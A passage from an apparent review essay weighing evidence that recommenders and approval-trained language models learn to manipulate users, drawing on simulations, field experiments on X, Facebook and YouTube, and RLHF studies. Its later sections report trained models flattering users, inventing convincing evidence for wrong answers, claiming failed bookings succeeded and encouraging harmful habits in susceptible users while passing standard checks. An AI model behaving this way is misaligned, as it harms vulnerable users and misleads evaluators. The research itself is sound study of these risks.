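They then scored the items each user picked three times, by the preferences she had at that moment, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with random feeds. If someone has moved from 130 to 270 degrees and picks an item at 270, it scores 1 by her present preferences but −0.77 by her initial ones. Averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, the totals were:

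| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Measured by the sum, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. The penalised versions were trained to optimise this sum, so their lead is unsurprising.

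The column for initial preferences is more informative about myopia. The penalised long-horizon recommender scores 6.21, the ordinary myopic one 1.99, and the ordinary long-horizon one −0.08. By this measure, about two thirds of the gap between the best and worst recommenders appears even without planning ahead.

The penalty reduces engagement by 8% compared with the myopic recommender and by 30% compared with the ordinary long-horizon recommender. The paper describes the loss as slight, but few companies would consider a 30% loss slight.

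In a real system, nobody can look up a user's preferences or the rule by which they change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both from records of past feeds and choices. In the other simulations, researchers wrote the rule by hand and used it directly. The network's predictions were almost as accurate as those of a method that had the true rule. A penalised recommender trained entirely on the network's imitation of users scored 15.52 when the researchers tested it on the original simulated users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one.

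The network did overrate the unpenalised recommenders. It gave the long-horizon one from the table a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33, although it still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. The method also requires designers to specify how a person's preferences lead to her choices, which they can only guess for real users. And the data were close to ideal, because the earlier recommenders had chosen their feeds largely at random. A platform's own records contain much less random variation.

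Random feeds are also a questionable model of what is natural. A feed of 30 random articles would include about ten from the opposing side. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, with a constant factor of 1.055, those ten would raise a strong left-wing user's click probability from 0.4 to about 0.68, while a feed of only left-wing articles would leave it at 0.4. The user shown random articles would therefore be more polarised, and a penalty that treated her as the "natural" user would push a recommender towards polarising people.

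### What depends on the modelled person

Even when researchers agree on a simulation's rules, a small choice of measure can reverse its conclusion. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (*Simulation as Experiment*, 2021) spent months reproducing a 2018 simulation of whether recommenders make users behave more alike than an ideal recommender would. The original study compared each user with the person whose tastes the algorithm currently rated as most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first used the person whose true tastes were most similar, an equally reasonable choice that changed one line of code among hundreds. Every recommender made behaviour more uniform than the ideal one did under the original measure, but two of the main algorithms made it less uniform under the other.

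Four groups found narrowing. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues and one other group, it starts with users' own preferences, while the other two groups traced it to the algorithms. Because the four define narrowing differently, and differ in much else, nobody can tell whether they disagree.

Newer simulations often use a language model as the user. The simulated users in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) have a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what they have seen. Researchers don't have to choose an equation for how the user changes, but the rule is then inside the language model, where it is much harder to inspect. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) describes one way this can go wrong. Designers of such simulators had assumed that one trait governed only how long a user browsed, but it also affected what the user engaged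 with, which distorted the satisfaction scores. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) notes that language models can reproduce some patterns in human survey answers. However, a survey records what people think at one time and doesn't show how months of recommendations change them.

*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) suggests a more modest use for simulation. A realistic model of users is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, but researchers can design artificial users to test how a recommender behaves in extreme cases. The experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans works well as such a test. If people polarise as its rule assumes, a standard learning method can detect this from clicks alone and exploit it without being programmed to. But more runs of the simulation can't show whether a right-wing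 article makes a real left-wing reader 5% more likely to click on the next left-wing one, has no effect on her, or makes her close the app.

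## What studies of real platforms found

Field experiments published in 2026 found that changing a social media feed can slightly change its readers' political attitudes. This supports part of link 3. Russell made a stronger claim, that recommenders push people towards extremes where their clicks are easier to predict. To test it, researchers would have to measure whether people became more predictable, or keener to click on the same posts. Most studies of real platforms have instead measured what a feed shows people or what they think about politics.

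### Long-horizon learning at Facebook and YouTube

By 2018 Facebook was using a long-horizon learner. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's reinforcement learning software, whose main published use was deciding which notifications to send. One of Freitas-Groff's readers had cited this use against him. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats *Horizon* as the clearest public account of how such a system runs on a live product.

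Facebook previously used models to predict how likely a person was to click on a notification and how likely the notification was to lead to a "meaningful interaction". A weighted sum of these predictions determined whether the person received it. This score didn't account for effects that appeared long afterwards or measure how much difference sending the notification made.

The new system treated the notifications that came up for one person as a sequence, and could send or drop each one. It earned reward for the person's activity on Facebook and paid a penalty for each notification it sent. A deep Q-network estimated Q, the total reward to come, for both choices. The system sent the notification if

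1 / (1 + e^−(Q(send) − Q(drop)))

reached a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A woman who will open the app anyway might have a Q of 9 for both choices, which gives 0.5, so the system leaves her alone. A man who has half forgotten the app might have a Q of 5 if he gets the notification and 4 if he doesn't, which gives 0.73, so the system sends it.

Gauci and colleagues reported significantly more activity and meaningful interactions for the types of notification the new system handled. A similar model for people who manage Facebook pages, trained on several weeks of data, improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering notification quality.

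So at least one large platform did use long-horizon learning, which removes one reason for dismissing link 2. But the paper doesn't show that the long horizon produced the gains, because the new system also compared sending with not sending, which the old one didn't do and a myopic learner could. In one user test, the new system performed about as well as the old one at first, then better over the following days as Facebook retrained it on responses from the users it served. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to better training data. That is plausible, but the curve could look the same if users were slowly getting into the habit of checking the app.

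Horizon also included a tool that checked whether a problem suited reinforcement learning. The tool looked for a feature of the situation that the system's actions could change and that predicted reward. If it found none, engineers could use a simpler bandit algorithm. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors treat the same pattern as a possible incentive for control, whereas Facebook's engineers saw it as a sign that reinforcement learning would work. The tool did not distinguish harmless features, such as how many notifications a person had already received that day, from habits or moods.

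*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, a 2019 paper by Chen, Beutel and colleagues, describes a system that YouTube used in production to choose videos by reinforcement learning. A revised version of *Horizon* cites it. Choosing videos is closer to Russell's worry than choosing notifications, since videos can change opinions in ways that notifications rarely do. But YouTube's use of reinforcement learning doesn't show whether any viewer changed.

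Published accounts of other feeds describe ordinary engagement prediction. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. Such predictions cover only what the user will do with the post in front of her. However, Milli and colleagues add that platforms also run user tests to find the ranking algorithms that best keep people coming back. These tests select algorithms for their effects over a longer period than the predictions cover.

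### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

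Turning on X's algorithmic feed shifted an index of opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. For example, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president than people who stayed on the chronological one. Their engagement with X was also 0.14 standard deviations higher. Turning the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on opinions or engagement. Neither change affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one.

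The experiment also found that people who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, a change that could last after they switched it off. Afterwards, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched, although this figure comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension. Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off did so little partly because its long-time users had already followed the accounts it promoted and went on seeing them. They acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

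People may have followed new accounts because the algorithm gave them new information, as in Freitas-Groff's objection, rather than because their tastes changed. The shift in opinions is better evidence for link 3, but it doesn't show that anyone became easier to please. Engagement rose while the algorithm was still choosing the posts. The average post it chose had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and such posts might engage anyone more. The researchers would have had to show both groups the same posts at the end to find out whether users had become easier to please.

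The direction of the shift doesn't fit Russell's account well either. He expected users to move towards whichever extreme suited them, but X's algorithm moved opinions in one direction, apparently mostly among Republicans and independents, and didn't measurably polarise anyone. It promoted conservative posts to both groups, which explains the direction without assuming that the algorithm tends to make people more predictable.

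### Feeds rearranged by researchers

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of the recent experiments, tested five new ranking algorithms. The researchers used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for six months around the 2024 election. They analysed 9,386 people, including a control group. One algorithm promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and demoted insulting ones, while another added stories from 95 credible news sources.

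Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person by about one percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the US over the last four decades, so it was growing long before feeds had recommenders.

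If hostile partisans were more engaged users, making them less hostile should reduce the time they spend on a platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures don't show whether reduced hostility changed active time, because the participants' feeds still differed from the control group's, so changes in the feed and changes in the people both affected the results. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, quotes Stray as saying that the team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

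An earlier, shorter experiment on X changed one kind of content more sharply. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude. After three days without changes, the researchers spent a week moving these posts down some users' feeds and adding more of them to others'.

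People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment. They also found no significant change in time spent on X, reposts or likes. This is weak evidence against link 4, since people who had grown more hostile did not become measurably more active. A larger study might have detected a small increase.

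These two experiments show that the content of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents. They don't show that the effect lasts, because Stray and colleagues surveyed people while their feeds were still altered, and Piccardi and colleagues did so a day after the experiment ended. They also don't show that the platforms' own algorithms had caused hostility, because people might grow friendlier after reading more conciliatory posts even if their usual feeds had never affected them.

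### Null results from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

The best-known evidence against political effects comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. In the main one, which Guess and colleagues published in 2023, some Facebook and Instagram users had chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. What they saw changed, but several of their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months, as Clementson (2026) notes in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. They also used the platforms less. Other Meta experiments removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and Stray and colleagues list these among the null results on polarisation.

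These results are evidence against the idea that a feed strongly affects opinions but that the effect fades once the feed changes. They are less informative about lasting changes. If years of algorithmic feeds had permanently altered people's tastes, both groups would have started the experiment with altered tastes, and changing one group's feed would not have undone that.

Fears of radicalisation on YouTube centred on "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme recommendations. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) tested for these using 100,000 automated accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Accounts with partisan histories received recommendations that matched their politics. The share from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels grew as the accounts followed the recommendations, but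 the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology. Because the accounts were automated, the study could measure what viewers would be offered but not whether it would change their opinions.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 people in the US to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. For each of 125 histories, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that history, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top video in the sidebar.

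On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. In a second test, accounts switched from mostly far-right videos to moderate ones, and far-right videos almost disappeared from their sidebars after about 30 videos. The homepage took longer to adjust. Such a quick response to a change in viewing suggests that the recommender follows people's tastes more than it holds them to an extreme.

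But the method can't show where those tastes came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measure a person's preference as the partisanship of what she watched minus the partisanship of what a rule-following account watched. If YouTube had made her more partisan years earlier, the method would count that as her own preference. They also note that YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so their data from 2021 and 2022 can't test what Russell wrote about the earlier system.

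Studies that follow real viewers over time come closer to testing whether people drift towards extremes. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, studies covering many months found that people did not, on average, watch more radical YouTube videos over time or within a session. What they watched there also closely matched what they read elsewhere online. This is evidence against a general drift, though an average could hide a change in a small group.

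Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured people's attitudes directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, using a copy of YouTube's interface whose recommendations they could slant. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. However, participants watched videos for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also acknowledged practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

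### Clicks and stated preferences

Engagement-based feeds also don't reliably give people what they say they want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the two feeds of 715 X users with the values those users reported in a survey. They found that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026), this happened because people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with.

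In their simulation of polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that people seldom click on articles from the other side, so the recommender had to give up clicks to polarise anyone. But if disagreement attracts engagement, a feed that maximises only immediate engagement will show people posts they dislike, and any hostility this causes would be a by-product.

Milli and colleagues had found a similar conflict at Twitter in February 2023. They asked 806 users about the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06) but wanted its political tweets less (by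 0.18). The study measured reactions to single tweets, and Milli and colleagues warn that those reactions may not last.

The researchers then selected the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. They showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The test was limited, with only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, but it suggests that a system trained on explicit approval may flatter people's political loyalties more than one trained on clicks. Assistants learn largely from explicit approval, so this result may be a better guide to their sycophancy than most findings about feeds.

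A ranking that keeps responding to its users could amplify such effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's choices continually updated the rankings that later participants saw. Together, personalising the rankings and rewarding engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content, compared with a neutral ranking. The experiment was controlled and did not take place on a real platform, and what people consume can change without any change in what they want.

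### Slow changes and missing measurements

The experiments that altered real feeds all recorded engagement, but did so while the feeds still differed:

| Experiment | Length of the change | Political attitudes | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm turned on | 7 weeks | More conservative opinions, no change in polarisation | Higher |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm turned off | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
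| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | Slightly less polarised | Lower on Facebook and Reddit, higher on X |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Warmer or colder towards the other party | No significant change |
| Meta's chronological feed | 3 months | No measurable change | Lower |

These engagement results don't show whether people became easier to please or whether their clicks became easier to predict. Russell's argument is about predictability. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. Heavy use may lead people to like the algorithm, or people who like it may use social media more, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

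The small and null effects count less against Russell if people change slowly. Suppose that an algorithm shifted its users' opinions by 0.02 standard deviations a month, and that turning it off stopped the shift. After seven weeks, users who still had the algorithm would differ from those who didn't by about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment as precise as the one in which Gauthier and colleagues turned the algorithm off would miss a difference of that size about seven times in ten. After five years, the difference would be 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect.

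But there is little reason to assume that influence keeps growing at the same rate. Stray and colleagues argue that users usually finish adjusting to a new algorithm within about three months, so a six-month experiment probably captures the full effect on them. That estimate comes from industry experience, and it may hold better for habits, such as time spent on a platform, than for political identity. In its summary of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

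The evidence fits poorly with a strong version of Russell's claim, that ordinary recommenders quickly make most of their users more extreme. The experiments found small effects or none, and the YouTube panels found no average drift over many months. It is still possible that some systems slowly change some users in ways that raise engagement. Nobody outside the companies has tested this weaker claim over several years, or tested whether recommenders that optimize for long-term engagement change people more than those that optimize only for immediate engagement.

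Experiments on individual users also miss any effect that reaches everyone. Clementson argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what there is to read. A control group reads posts from the same writers, so comparing users can't detect the change. This effect would change what people are offered before it changed what they want, but it could do so for a whole population at once.

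Researchers could test Russell's claim directly by assigning people to different recommenders for a long time and comparing how well one fixed model predicted each group's clicks. Few people outside the companies can control feeds for that long or record the results, but Stray and colleagues came close with an extension that recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions. Researchers could use such records to check whether people who grew less hostile to the other party also became harder to predict, as Russell's third premise implies.

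## Experiments that train language models on human approval

Researchers outside a platform cannot retrain its feed, but they can train a language model on human approval and compare its behaviour before and after. These experiments are well suited to testing link 2, but they are weaker evidence on links 3 and 4 because most measure the model's behaviour and not changes in its raters.

### Raters who prefer agreement

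In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models trained with RLHF, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues recount in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Perez's team gave the models multiple-choice questions in which a user first described his views on politics, philosophy or language research, and the models tended to choose the answer that matched those views.

Sharma and colleagues found the same tendency when five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

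To find out whether raters had encouraged this, they used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, with raters favouring answers that agreed, other things being equal. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points.

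The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, because they had no internet access and couldn't always tell which answer was true. The misconceptions were somebody else's, so the raters were not rewarding flattery of their own opinions.

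### Wrong answers that raters accept

If raters sometimes mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one, training might make models more persuasive without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with one model that answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another that wrote short programs.

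For the questions, separate experiments used two different reward models. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other was specific to the task and trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

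| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more accurate. The trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented evidence that people found more convincing. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, and its faulty programs could still pass every test the evaluators thought of.

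Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's errors on the original and the RLHF-trained models, without telling the evaluators which was which. Most made more errors on the trained models. The researchers conclude that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate, but the evaluators had not changed, so the difference was in the outputs. These results are evidence that training can produce outputs that win undeserved approval, but not that it changes the raters.

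These results are also less general than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the models' inputs. According to the full critique, on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, the question-answering model received only the first few hundred words of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. Neither model could learn to recognise a correct answer, so training could improve little beyond how convincing the arguments sounded.

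The critics reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, in which about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

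Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack full information. This is a reasonable defence of studying that situation, but the paper had presented the setup as standard practice. The safest conclusion is that training on approval can produce convincing mistakes when neither the model nor its judge can get at the truth, but may reward accuracy when both have the information they need.

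### Rounds of simulated thumbs-up

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, thinks the danger is greater when the feedback comes from users. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Carroll and Marcus Williams led the most direct test of what happens when developers train on user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

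Real users would have been exposed to harmful advice, so language models played their part. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, starting from one of about 130,000 situations that another language model had written.
2. A language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
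3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

The training method, KTO, learns from separate good and bad examples, so nobody has to compare two answers to the same message. This suits real feedback, since a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer.

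Three of the four settings mostly reward the model for satisfying preferences users already have. In *therapy talk*, users want to continue a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling, and give high ratings to replies that encourage them. In *political questions*, users reveal their opinions and like replies that agree with them. In *booking assistance*, the booking system fails, but users can't see this and give low ratings to replies that mention the error.

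Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called this borrowing, praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid detection. In the political setting, the model came to agree with even the most extreme views. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their trips. Talking users out of their trips influences what they want, but its purpose is to avoid a bad rating in the current conversation.

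Williams and colleagues also tested whether the therapy results would hold when few users rated harmful encouragement highly, by mixing in users who gave higher ratings to sound advice. The model received a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

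The model gains the same amount from encouraging a susceptible user whether such users are rare or common. When they are rare, it only has fewer examples to learn from.

In follow-up experiments, the model learned to target susceptible users even without the word "gullible", when the only visible difference was that they preferred red to blue. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model could identify susceptible users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender also began by identifying the type of user, but it then polarised that user. The therapy model did not have to make users easier to please, because it found some who already were.

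Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible. An assistant's average sycophancy score may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats a vulnerable minority. The researchers tried several mitigations, which helped in some settings but in others had little effect or led to subtler manipulation.

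These results depend on ratings that the researchers designed their prompts to produce. The researchers claim only that some real users plausibly rate this way, not that users typically do. For link 2, however, the experiment has an advantage over Wen's, because the initial model behaved well in nearly all of these situations and its earlier safety training discouraged the behaviour that emerged. Larger models, up to Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

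### Advice that changes what the user does

The fourth setting, *action advice*, comes closest to the old forecast. The user is undecided about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. The model gives advice, a simulation determines whether the user goes ahead, and the conversation continues. A user who goes ahead has a good experience, which can raise her ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model can therefore earn more approval later by influencing her decision.

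Suppose a user rates a balanced answer about smoking 7, decides not to smoke, and rates the next reply 6, for an average of 6.5. If the answer leaves out the health risks, the user rates it only 6, but then smokes, enjoys it and rates the next reply 9, for an average of 7.5. A method that scored each reply only by its own rating would favour the balanced answer. Williams and colleagues scored conversations by their average rating and trained on every reply in the selected ones, so their method would favour the answer that leads the user to smoke.

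Through training, the model learned to leave out the negative consequences of risky actions, and simulated users became much more likely to take those actions.

This matches the structure of link 2, in which behaviour that alters the user spreads and later approval rises. But it isn't conclusive, because a user who is tempted to smoke might also rate the encouraging answer itself more highly. Training a second model only on ratings of the first reply would distinguish the two explanations. If that model steered users just as much, the later ratings could not be the cause. Krueger and colleagues used context swapping for a similar purpose.

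The change in the user is also slight. She has done one thing and is pleased with the result, and nothing in the setting requires her tastes or standards to have changed by the next day. The researchers built the simulation so that harmful actions make people more generous raters, so this effect is not a finding of the experiment. They acknowledge that such actions would not realistically lead to good experiences so consistently. They also avoid calling any of their results feedback tampering, because they think the term fits deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in someone's preferences or values.

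### Ten steps instead of two

The main experiments used conversations in which the model replied once or twice. In exploratory experiments, the same team tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour over one or two, although many of the earlier writers had expected longer horizons to make manipulation worse.

The researchers attribute this to their training method. Training became unstable over longer horizons, so they suspected that the method was not good enough at optimising several steps together. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

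Their explanation is plausible, since delayed effects are hard to learn from. Another possibility is that the settings offered little additional reward for slow influence, in which case even a perfect optimiser would have behaved much as it did over two steps. In their 2022 simulation of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some preferences yield more reward than others, so a long-horizon learner could gain by shifting users towards them. A good test for language models would need simulated users whose standards can shift gradually over many messages, and a calculation showing that shifting those standards increases the model's reward.

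The best available experiment provides no evidence for the most distinctive part of the forecast, that a model will learn to spend many steps making someone easier to please. Almost all the harm it found came from short-term incentives. This null result does not refute the forecast.

### Whether approval is the cause of sycophancy

Training on approval can produce sycophancy in an experiment, but it may not be the main reason ordinary assistants are sycophantic. Developers usually train a *base* model, which only continues text, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before training it on preferences. Sycophancy could arise in the base model or at either later stage.

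Sharma and colleagues had already found that Claude 2 was sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage, but two forms became less common when they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of several answers from another model. They noted that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, yet it remained after training. Training on human approval may therefore preserve sycophancy that was already there.

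Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced three openly published models through every stage. They used three tests, which measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion (the test from Perez's team), or protected a user's self-image when giving advice. Averaged over the three models, the sycophancy scores were:

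| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protecting self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later rise was in OLMo 3, whose score on the opinion test went from 81.8% after preference training to 93.5% in its final version. That rise followed a training stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct, rather than answers people approve of.

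Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In each model, the four datasets with the strongest effect all came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers warn that this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the datasets cause sycophancy. They conclude that developers' choice of data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences.

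Their evidence makes it hard to argue that sycophancy always begins with training on approval, but it doesn't show what heavier training of that kind would do. The models in the study learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates new answers and rewards the best, so it can find flattering answers that weren't in any dataset. And if older assistants wrote some of the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, those answers could pass on sycophancy that the assistants had learned from training on approval.

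Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used three collections of human judgements to study how much raters like agreement. They separated agreement with claims that deserve it from agreement with claims that don't. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

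| Source of judgements | All claims | True factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only weakly prefer agreement, and they often have good reason to. But Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured answers that agreed with mistaken claims about morality and relationships. By contrast, Community Alignment's annotators, recruited from five countries to capture diverse values, slightly disfavoured such answers. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, so their ratings may be a better guide to what thumbs-up data would reward.

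Training can amplify a weak preference among raters. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, or 59% to 41% excluding ties. Suppose two kinds of answer differed only in agreeableness, and a model initially gave each half the time. Under the idealised formula from Shapira and colleagues, training at unit strength would raise the share of agreeable answers to 59%, and training at five times that strength would raise it to about 85%. Real answers differ in many other ways, and raters' preference for accuracy would limit the effect.

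An AI judge can push a model towards sycophancy, as human raters can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. They chose values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. When the judging criteria emphasised these values, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played them down.

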